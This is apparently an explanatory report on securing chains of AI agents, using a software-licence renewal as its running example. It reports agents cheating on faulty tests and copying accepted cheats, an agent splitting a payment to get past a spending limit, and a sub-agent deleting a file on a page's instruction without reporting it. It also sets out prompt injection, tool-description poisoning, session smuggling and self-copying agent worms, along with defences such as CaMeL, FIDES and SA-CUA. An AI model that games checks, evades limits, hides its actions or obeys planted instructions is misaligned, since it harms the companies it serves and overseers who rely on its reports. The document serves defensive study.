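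A purchasing agent can face an impossible task, such as renewing a licence for less than the supplier will accept. If the quote is $5,600 and the payment tool rejects anything above $5,000, an agent that persists might make two payments of $2,800. This can happen even though the agent isn't trying to break into anything and its developer's safeguards are normally switched on.

### How bad conduct spreads between agents

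*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade it to write code tailored to the test, and told it to abort and explain if it could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent of agents cheated. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated. The same model cheated only 7 per cent of the time when tested alone, so calculating a long chain's reliability from individual rates would be far too optimistic in this case.

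Catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. After an honest agent warned the others in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the record had already marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the record had not labelled it.

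In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Handing over a short statement instead of the whole conversation may therefore stop some bad behaviour from carrying over.

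The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A purchasing chain has fewer examples to copy, but it may have some. If the planner's notes from last year record that splitting a renewal into two smaller payments got it past the limit, this year's planner may well split the payment again.

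In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how the whole result can go unchecked when each agent has only part of the work. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and the budget.

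With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

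The teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap between teams and single agents. On the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else, therefore explains the sepsis results well but the news results poorly.

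Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document, and an agent acting as safety lead was responsible for the whole product and free to change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team, and 24 points higher with a single agent than with the ordinary team. On the news task, the remedy closed about two-thirds of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

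### What a handoff should contain

A typed task statement is a form with fixed fields, such as a product code or an amount, which software can check for missing or malformed entries. Free text makes it easy for an agent to fill a gap with a guess. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, point out that an assumption that was harmless during discussion becomes much more important once another agent builds on it. In the renewal, the planner's statement for the research agent could read as follows:

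- **Task:** find the current list price of one product.
- **Product:** the product code in the current contract, with the contract's reference number.
- **Sources:** the supplier's public website.
- **Not allowed:** placing orders, creating accounts, contacting the supplier or substituting another product.
- **Return:** the price, the product code on the page, the page's address, the date and the relevant passage.
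- **Stop and report if:** the code is not on the site, two pages disagree or 20 pages have produced no answer.

The planner cannot complete this form until the records agent has read the contract. This prevents the original mistake, in which the research agent decided which edition the company used. The form cannot verify that a correctly formatted code is the right one, or that a web page is trustworthy.

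The statement should include limits because an agent may otherwise treat anything it can reach as permitted, as Opus 4.7 did. But written limits are not enough. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had an explicit rule against cheating, and cheating still occurred. Software has to enforce the important limits, and the credentials passed at a handoff should not allow more than the statement does.

Agents should send their results with the evidence needed to check them. For the quote, that evidence is the supplier's document and the contract line with the product code. Another agent's assurance that it checked the edition, or that the manager approved the purchase, is not evidence. The receiving agent should be able to look up the approval in a system that the sender cannot edit.

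An independent check reaches its own result from the evidence before considering the sender's explanation. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Ordinary software should do the checks that require no judgement, such as comparing two product codes. When judgement is needed, a different model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, though MAESTRO's AI judges sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong in the same run. The check should also cover how the agent got the result, since checking the result alone would approve the gym booking.

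Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Keeping rejected work out of the records that other agents read would also be sensible, although Vaid did not test whether this stops mistakes from spreading.

One named person or agent should be responsible for the result of the whole chain. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments could change anyone's work, but in a purchasing chain that much power would create another agent that could do a lot of damage. It would be safer if the lead could see every handoff and stop the payment but not make one. Nobody has shown that this weaker role works as well, so a company that adopts it should test it.

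A stop condition states when an agent must give up and whom it must tell. Reporting that a task cannot be done within the limits has to count as an acceptable result, or the agent has a reason to look for a way around them. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. It also expects staff to pause an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so stopping is the default when they are unsure.

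### What the checks cost in the renewal

The figures below are rough estimates for a company with 40 renewals a year.

| Check | In the renewal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typed task statement | Product code, supplier and permitted sources in fixed fields | A day or two to design; unusual purchases will not fit |
| Stated limits | No new accounts, substitute products or split payments | Some tasks return to a person who would have allowed an exception |
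| Attached evidence | The quote and one line of the contract | More text for the agents to read; confidential terms could spread if the extract is too long |
| Independent check | Software compares the product codes in the contract and the quote | Almost nothing to run; someone must update the codes when the supplier changes them |
| Responsible person | A buyer who can stop the payment | Five minutes per renewal, or a little over three hours a year |
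| Stop conditions | The planner reports to the manager if a payment fails | Delay, and possibly a lapsed licence |

Comparing the product codes is the best value because it costs almost nothing and catches the wrong edition before the company spends $4,200 on it. This check should run as soon as the quote arrives, when the company can correct the mistake by asking for another quote rather than seeking a refund after payment.

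Checking every step would be a poor use of money. If each check independently rejects 2 per cent of good results by mistake, twenty checks would interrupt about a third of faultless runs, while five would interrupt about a tenth. The company can leave the research agent's individual page visits unchecked and concentrate on the product code, the quote and the payment instructions.

Stop conditions cause little disruption only if the chain starts early enough. If a planner begins a month before the licence expires, it can return a $5,600 quote to the manager, who may raise the limit or look for another supplier. If it begins the day before, the manager will be under pressure to approve whatever the planner has found.

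## How malicious content and components enter a chain

Checks at a handoff work best against honest mistakes. An attacker can write text that passes them and put it where an agent will read it, or persuade the company to add an attacker-controlled tool or agent to its chain, either by running it or by connecting to it. Neither approach requires breaking into the company's systems.

### Web pages, files and emails

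Attackers already plant instructions for AI agents on the public web. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding them on live websites. They included one to send $5,000 to an attacker's PayPal account and another to buy a paid plan for an online service. Attempts to trigger payments made up 6.2 per cent of what Unit 42 detected. The largest group, at 28.6 per cent, was intended only to make a model produce irrelevant output.

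A person who opens such a page often won't see the instructions it contains. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page's code that a browser does not display. Most of the instructions followed a few templates, and their purposes ranged from protecting a site's content to manipulating reputations. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 per cent, among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

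That low rate is only partly reassuring, because a common template is not written for any particular company's agents. An attacker who wanted to redirect licence payments would tailor the text to that task.

The threat appears to be growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google scanned several versions of a public web archive and found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a steeper rise, of about fivefold, in detections by the security company Check Point between March and May 2026. Check Point's figure also depends on whose prompts it observes, so Google's repeated scan better measures what is on the web.

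Neither figure measures how often agents obeyed. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a reviewer in actual use.

Sometimes the supplier itself writes the text. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, which it had used as part of its anti-abuse measures. If the licence supplier did the same, the research agent could hand over whatever the planner had told it, possibly including the $5,000 ceiling. A company therefore cannot assume a page is safe just because it belongs to a reputable supplier.

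The same kind of text works in a file or an email. It can also appear in a contract that the supplier drafted, so the records agent needs as much protection as the research agent.

### Why a chain is easier to redirect than one model

A single model that reads a hostile page has to take the harmful action itself. In a chain, one agent reads, another decides and another acts, so none of them may see enough to become suspicious. Suppose the supplier's page carries a false notice that prices are available only to customers who have paid a small verification fee to a certain account:

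1. The research agent reads the notice and reports it accurately. It has no power to pay anyone, so the report seems harmless.
2. The planner has not seen the page. It treats the notice as a finding from its own sub-agent, and getting past obstacles is part of its job.
3. The planner instructs the payment agent to pay the fee.
4. The payment agent receives an ordinary instruction from the agent it normally obeys, and pays.

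*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested an attack of this kind on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The attack used only hostile content, with no malicious agents. When a user asked for the contents of a web page, a false error message led the agents to download and run a program that would give the attacker control of the computer. Averaged across models, the malicious code ran between 45 and 64 per cent of the time in the five configurations. For individual models, the rate ranged from 2 to 100 per cent.

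Triedman and colleagues also tested ordinary prompt injections from earlier research, which succeeded no more than 1 per cent of the time. They attribute the difference to the attacks' targets, since ordinary injection tries to take over one agent's reasoning, while their attack falsifies the error messages and status reports that the planner uses to decide which agent acts next. A model may also be less likely to follow text that tells it to abandon its task than text that appears to explain how to finish it.

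The attack sometimes succeeded even when an agent refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the planner, which ordered it to run the code. A refusal protects a chain only if the planner receives it and stops because of it.

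Triedman and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family and two from Google's Gemini 1.5 family, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks per model on teams of a planner and several sub-agents. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still work. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks in the same test, which may have kept its attack success rate down. Anthropic also reported low rates for Opus 5, although the browser agents in its 129 scenarios were not passing work to one another.

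Better models have made the attack much harder, but it is still possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a chain of three agents on GPT-5.2 and gave each one a defence that stops outside text from changing that agent's own plan. They asked the planner to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider as well. The database agent and the planner both kept to their plans, but the planner pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treated as untrusted became a trusted instruction for the next.

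They also prove that the problem is not limited to this chain. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted text, if the agents can look something up and use the result in a request to another agent, some task will let the untrusted text shape an agent's instructions. The proof does not establish how often this happens. Across the 949 attacked tasks, defending each agent separately reduced the attack success rate to 0.5 per cent with GPT-4.1, 0.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and zero with the other three models. In every attack that still worked, untrusted text shaped one agent's request to another.

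A filter at the edge of the system may not help. In tests reported in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and input filters never inspected those messages. The planner's instruction to pay a verification fee would look like internal traffic, even though a stranger had supplied the account number.

### Tools and their descriptions

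An agent decides which tool to use by reading the tools' descriptions, which come from whoever runs the tool server. A poisoned description adds instructions for the model. These can change how the model uses other tools, because it reads all the descriptions together. PolicyLayer, which publishes a reference on MCP security, calls this tool shadowing. In the renewal, the description of a currency converter could include an instruction to copy every supplier message to another address. The planner could follow it without ever using the converter, and while the messaging tool was working correctly.

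A description can also change after the company has approved it. In April 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that offered a fact of the day. The second time it started, the server supplied a new description containing instructions for the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp history through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool. PolicyLayer classes the method as documented research rather than an attack on real users, but says it works against any application that remembers an approval without checking whether the description has changed. Unlike a hostile web page, a poisoned description affects every later session that uses the server.

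Criminals have used a cruder method on real victims. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported on two MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub that posed as tools for checking reward points at cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the servers installed software that steals data and a program that hijacks the clipboard, where a user may have copied a payment address. The 23 cryptocurrency wallets linked to the clipboard program had received about $49,900 since February.

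The malicious code in this attack ran as soon as the agent's application started the server, before any tool call, so asking the user to approve each call would not have stopped it. The attack involved no prompt injection, and the quality of the model made no difference. If someone in the purchasing team installed a fake price-comparison server, the attacker could control a company computer before the planner requested any prices.

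Public directories give little protection against such servers. The security company OX examined 15,465 listed MCP servers and found that the marketplaces did not vet them, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of the servers were on expired domains. Anyone who registers an expired domain could answer requests from agents that still trust the old address, so a server that was safe when a company connected to it can later be replaced by a malicious one.

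A genuine tool can also let attackers in. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that hackers exploited a flaw in an MCP server run by the hosting company Mittwald, compromising 56 customer projects and going unnoticed for eight days. Customers who had checked that the server belonged to Mittwald would still have been at risk.

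### Memory and instructions that copy themselves

Memory can make a single successful injection last. Suppose the research agent reports the planted account number and the planner saves it in its notes as the supplier's new payment details. Even if the company cleans up the web page the next day, a planner running a year later will still read the number in its notes and have no reason to connect it with the page.

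SmarterArticles, citing Check Point's research, reports that attackers have begun planting malicious configuration files that agents load and trust across sessions. Such a file is more dangerous than a false entry in a list of facts because an agent treats its configuration as rules to follow. Any agent that can edit its own configuration can therefore turn something it read once into a rule it follows in later sessions.

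A malicious instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on to other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. The attacker only has to send one message to a channel that several agents share. The agent that reads it copies the instruction into its own configuration, obeys it at every restart and sends it to other agents it meets.

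The full cycle succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models, and the instruction spread through as many as five agents in succession. In follow-up tests with repeated restarts, no agent removed it. Running the agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can change, stopped the attack completely. However, none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

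These are laboratory results from isolated private networks, and none of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The success rate may be much lower on the strongest current models. Even so, the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can adopt one another's goals without an attacker encouraging them.

Relying on a summary to remove hostile text would be risky. The instruction in AgentWorm weakened when agents retold it in their own words, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an automated method for producing instructions that survive summarising. When the planner condenses its sub-agents' reports into a few lines, it may therefore remove the evidence of where an instruction came from but leave the instruction intact.

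### Remote agents and impostors

Unlike a web page, a remote agent can respond to another agent's questions. In *agent session smuggling*, which Unit 42 demonstrated in October 2025, a malicious remote agent slips extra requests into an otherwise normal exchange. The attack exploits the trust that one agent places in another over a whole session. Unit 42 found no flaw in the A2A protocol itself, and the attack could work with any protocol that retains earlier turns of a conversation.

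In the renewal, the planner might begin by asking for a quote. The sales agent asks which edition the company uses and how many people use it, which are both reasonable questions. It then asks who approves purchases and what last year's budget was. Finally, it offers a discount if the planner arranges a deposit today. Each request follows naturally from the one before, and the sales agent can adjust the next one to the planner's answer. The user may see only a quote at the end.

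A malicious agent can attack before the conversation starts. To find suitable remote agents, a planner reads their agent cards, which the agents' owners write. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates how a malicious agent can put instructions in its card. If the planner's software copies the card into the model's context without marking it as outside material, the model may follow those instructions.

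An impostor can also lie in its card, for example by using the supplier's name, claiming to handle renewals and quoting an attractive price for a licence it cannot sell. Unit 42 recommends cryptographically signed cards, which would help the planner confirm who issued one. A signed card can still be unsafe, because a real supplier can sign one that contains instructions for the customer's agents. Keysight's attack and session smuggling are research demonstrations, but criminals already use impostor tools, such as the fake MCP servers, for theft.

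### What the defender would see

A chain's final answer is unreliable evidence of whether the chain was attacked. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent deleted the file and returned the advice. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the same page, confirmed that the advice was accurate and also followed the deletion instruction. The planner accepted both reports, and its answer to the user did not mention the deletion.

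This was a single run with MiniMax models, but it shows that a checker, a common safeguard, faces the same attack if it reads the same hostile page. In the renewal, an agent that verifies the account number should look it up in the company's supplier records without opening the web page.

The signs are more likely to appear in the records of tool calls, messages and configuration changes. Most of these signs can also have an innocent cause.

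| Entry point | What the defender would see in the renewal | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The payment instruction names a payee or account that is not in the supplier's record | The supplier has changed banks |
| Contract file or email | After an error message, the records agent asks for a new tool that can run programs | The file is damaged or in an unusual format |
| Tool description | The description differs from the approved version, or the planner starts copying messages to a new address | The tool's owner has released an update |
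| New tool server | The server downloads a program before any agent has called it | The server is installing components it needs |
| Shared memory | The planner's notes contain a payment rule that no employee wrote | The planner recorded a real lesson from last year |
| Sales agent | Its questions move from the product to budgets, approvers or deposits | It is following an ordinary sales script |
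| Impostor agent | The quote comes from an agent at an address the company has not used before | The supplier has moved its service |
| Any hijacked sub-agent | The research agent asks for access to contracts or the bank account | Someone gave it the wrong task |

The changed payee is the easiest sign to act on because software can compare the account number with the supplier's record. The research agent's request for bank access is almost as clear, since no renewal requires it. A convincing reason from the agent is not enough to justify granting such a request, because the reason may have come from the same page as the attack.

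The sales agent's questions are the hardest to judge because a buyer would expect some of them. A rule that stopped every conversation about budgets would interrupt many honest negotiations. The company can monitor what the planner reveals more easily than it can work out what the sales agent intends.

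## Keeping untrusted content from choosing the next step

No filter catches every hostile page, so it is safer to assume that some hostile text will reach a model and to limit what that text can cause. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state this as a rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this rule, so they propose designs that give up some generality to meet it.

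### Fixing the plan first

In the simplest design for a task with several steps, the agent lists all its tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and ordinary software then allows only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email.

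For the licence renewal, the plan could be to read the contract, look up the product on the supplier's site, request a quote and pay it. The false notice about a verification fee would then fail, because the plan doesn't include that payment. The planted account number would still work if the plan takes it from the supplier's site.

Hostile text can affect the plan if it arrives before planning starts. It could be in the part of a supplier's email that the manager pastes into the request, or in a poisoned tool description.

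### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Most plans need a model to read something messy, such as a price page. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models for this. The planning model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools. The reading model's answer goes into a named variable. The planning model can pass this variable to a tool without seeing its value, which ordinary software fills in when the tool runs.

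A stricter version uses a separate reading model for each document and accepts only a yes or no from each. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent collects this month's invoices. A hostile file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

Willison (2025) acknowledges a gap in the two-model design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the reading model to return a different address. The planning model then sends the document to the attacker without ever seeing the hostile text. The planted account number could reach the payment tool in the same way.

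### CaMeL: the plan as a program

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, to close this gap. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It knows the request and the available tools, but not the data that the tools will return. A simplified program for the renewal might be:

```
contract = find_contract(supplier)
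page     = read_page(contract.price_page)
account  = reading_model("Find the account for payments", page)
quote    = request_quote(contract.product_code)
pay(account, quote.amount)
```

CaMeL has its own interpreter, the software that runs the program. For each line, the interpreter does the following:

1. It checks the policy for the tool, using the labels on the values that the program wants to pass to it.
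2. If the policy allows the call, it runs the tool and labels the result with its source and who may read it.
3. When the program derives a new value from an old one, it carries the old labels over.

The variable `account` therefore keeps the label of the web page, even though a model extracted the number. If the policy for `pay` requires an account from the company's supplier records, the interpreter blocks the last line or holds it for a person's approval. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, but a label describes a piece of data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense carries the right to use something.

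The program and the policies give separate kinds of protection. Even without policies, hostile text cannot add a call that the program lacks, but it can supply the account number for a payment that the program already contains.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner from Microsoft. FIDES chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and uses labels to decide what the planning model may see. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of everyone allowed to read the data.

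When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If the labels are (i₁, R₁) and (i₂, R₂), where i is integrity and R is the set of permitted readers, the result has the label

(i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i₁ ⊔ i₂ is trusted only if both inputs are. Suppose the purchasing and legal teams may read a contract, while purchasing and finance may read the purchase request. Only purchasing may read a summary of the two. If the summary also draws on a web page, it becomes untrusted.

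The agent's conversation also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. An ordinary agent that opens one web page would therefore have an untrusted conversation, and could not pay anyone afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing any result that would make the conversation's label stricter in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without opening it, or have a reading model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but this gives the conversation the stricter label.

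Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to act and the values used in the action are trusted. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. A company can relax the first policy for particular values, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

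### The licence payment with labels

The labels in the renewal could look like this:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 ceiling | Manager's purchase request | Trusted | Company |
| Product code | Buyer's entry in the contract register | Trusted | Company, supplier |
| Account number on the website | Supplier's web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Quote of $4,200 | Sales agent | Untrusted | Company, supplier, bank |
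| Account number on file | Supplier record kept by finance staff | Trusted | Company, supplier, bank |

The product code comes from the buyer's entry because the supplier drafted the contract itself, so the contract's text is untrusted.

A policy that required every value in a payment to be trusted would block all renewals, because the price always comes from the supplier. A workable policy treats the values separately. It requires the payee's account to be trusted but allows an untrusted amount if software confirms that the amount does not exceed the ceiling.

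When the planner tries to pay the account number from the website, the enforcement point refuses because the number is untrusted. Software then uses the supplier number in the purchase request to look up the supplier's record, and compares the account number there with the one from the website. The lookup must not use a name or reference from the web page, or the attacker could choose which record it finds. If the account numbers match, the payment goes ahead. If they don't, someone in finance calls the supplier on a number already on file.

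The company could skip the comparison and always pay the account on file. That would protect it from the planted number just as well, but it would send money to a closed account if the supplier had really changed banks.

The confidentiality labels stop the planner from sending the ceiling to the sales agent, because the supplier is not a permitted reader. But if the planner has read the ceiling, its entire conversation becomes company-only, and the policy blocks even a request for a price. The ceiling therefore belongs in a variable that only the payment check can read. The supplier can still learn something about the ceiling from a rejected quote, because Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions.

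### Endorsing a value before using it

Comparing the account number with the supplier record is an example of endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, an agent that relies heavily on endorsement.

SA-CUA operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, so trusted buttons and hostile text can appear side by side. It shows its planning model only the parts of the screen that its rules mark as trusted and blacks out the rest. A reading model sees the full screen and answers questions in a fixed format, such as a date or a web address, but the planning model receives only a reference to each answer. The planning model can report the value to the user without seeing it, but must endorse the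 value before reading it or using it in an action with consequences.

To endorse a value, one part of the system works out what the value should be from trusted sources, without seeing the untrusted candidate. Ordinary software then checks whether the two match. Asking another model whether the candidate looks right would be unsafe, because the candidate could contain text that persuades the model to approve it. In one test, a forum thread linked to a program with the owner's name slightly misspelt. The planning model supplied a different name from memory, software confirmed that name through GitHub, and the agent installed the genuine program. Requiring the answer to be a web address would not have blocked the false link, because it was also a web address.

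One of Seip and colleagues' test tasks closely resembles the licence payment. A user asks the agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number, which appears only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent makes the payment, but SA-CUA cannot complete the task because it has nothing to check the number against.

Endorsement was not the main source of protection in the tests. When Seip and colleagues removed both endorsement and the policy checks, attacks that substituted a false value succeeded in only 3.8 per cent of tasks with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The masked screen still hid the hostile instructions. SA-CUA does not protect secrets, so it would not stop an agent from revealing the ceiling.

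### What the protection costs

These designs stop nearly all the attacks in published tests, but they also prevent agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table compares each design with an unprotected agent on the same tasks. The CaMeL results come from *Kairos* (2026), which introduces a competing defence and includes a run of CaMeL with its policies switched on. In the last two rows, the planning model is GPT-5.6 Luna and the attack figures are for tasks in which the attacker substitutes a false value.

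| Design | Test | Successful attacks, unprotected → protected | Harmless tasks solved, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL with policies | *Kairos*, AgentDojo | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| SA-CUA | Seip and colleagues, computer use | 38.5% → 0% | Websites: 91.9% → 49.5%; desktop: 58.3% → 38.9% |
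| CaMeL adapted to screens | Seip and colleagues, computer use | 38.5% → 0% | Websites: 91.9% → 19.2%; desktop: 58.3% → 8.3% |

The 84 and 50 per cent in the table are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Costa and colleagues present their result more favourably, reporting that FIDES solved 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner, but that planner had to obey the same policies, which cut its success rate to about 42 per cent. The count of zero successful attacks also favours FIDES, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the data fields where AgentDojo plants its attacks. A company would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker can write to.

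CaMeL might do better with more exact descriptions of what each tool returns. Its planning model needs them because it writes its program before seeing any data, and researchers testing a competitor have little reason to perfect them. But other tests also found that CaMeL's protections made it much less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which also introduces a competing design, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent enforced its labels throughout and solved about as many of those tasks as CaMeL did without the checks. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

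SA-CUA also uses more computing. In successful runs, its planning model processed 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models handle) as the unprotected agent. Storing and reusing repeated text reduced its cost to 4.2 times that of the unprotected agent.

The strongest models benefit less from this protection, at least against the attacks in these tests. Claude Opus 5, with its provider's standard safeguards, resisted all ten attacks that Seip and colleagues tried on it and finished all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the ten, each time emailing a confidential sales report to an impostor. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the model's defences.

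For the renewal, the protection is worth having on every route that ends in a payment. The average drop in completed tasks is a poor guide to how often the renewal would fail. AgentDojo has 97 different tasks, and in the banking group many of FIDES's failures were intended refusals, such as those where the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A company that renews licences the same way each time can write the program once, test it and fix what goes wrong.

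### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A fixed plan fails if the agent learns something that calls for a different plan. Costa and colleagues classified 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but 10 per cent or less of its travel and office tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the tasks their protected agents failed to programs that committed to a plan too early. In some runs, a sub-agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the parent's program continued anyway. A renewal program could accept the wrong edition in the same way unless it compares the product codes.

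Other kinds of defence also struggle when tasks change along the way. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on such tasks using GPT-4o, and all of them solved far fewer than they had on AgentDojo. The best of the five, Meta SecAlign, trains a model to resist injection instead of fixing the plan in advance. Its success rate fell from about 80 per cent to 53 per cent.

The usual answer is to plan for the alternatives in advance. In FIDES, the reading model can choose from a short list, such as "available", "discontinued" or "price on request", and the planning model then opens only that answer and continues accordingly. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, although they left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. Seip and colleagues object that even a single yes or no can steer the agent. If the program responds to "discontinued"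 by buying the replacement product, a hostile page can cause that purchase without giving any instruction. The program should therefore contain only branches that the company would accept on the supplier's word. For example, if the supplier's page lists the licence as discontinued, the program could end the run and notify the manager.

*Language-Based Agent Control* describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a sub-agent can keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but its labels restrict which tools it can use. The research agent could then follow links on the supplier's site but not submit an order form.

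### When someone rewrites the text

Labels are useful only while they stay attached to the data, and the attack through the job-applicant database worked because they were lost at a handoff. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues split each handoff into an instruction that the receiving agent's planning model reads and a set of labelled variables that it cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the renewal, the planner would tell the payment agent to pay the supplier's quote and pass the account number and amount as variables.

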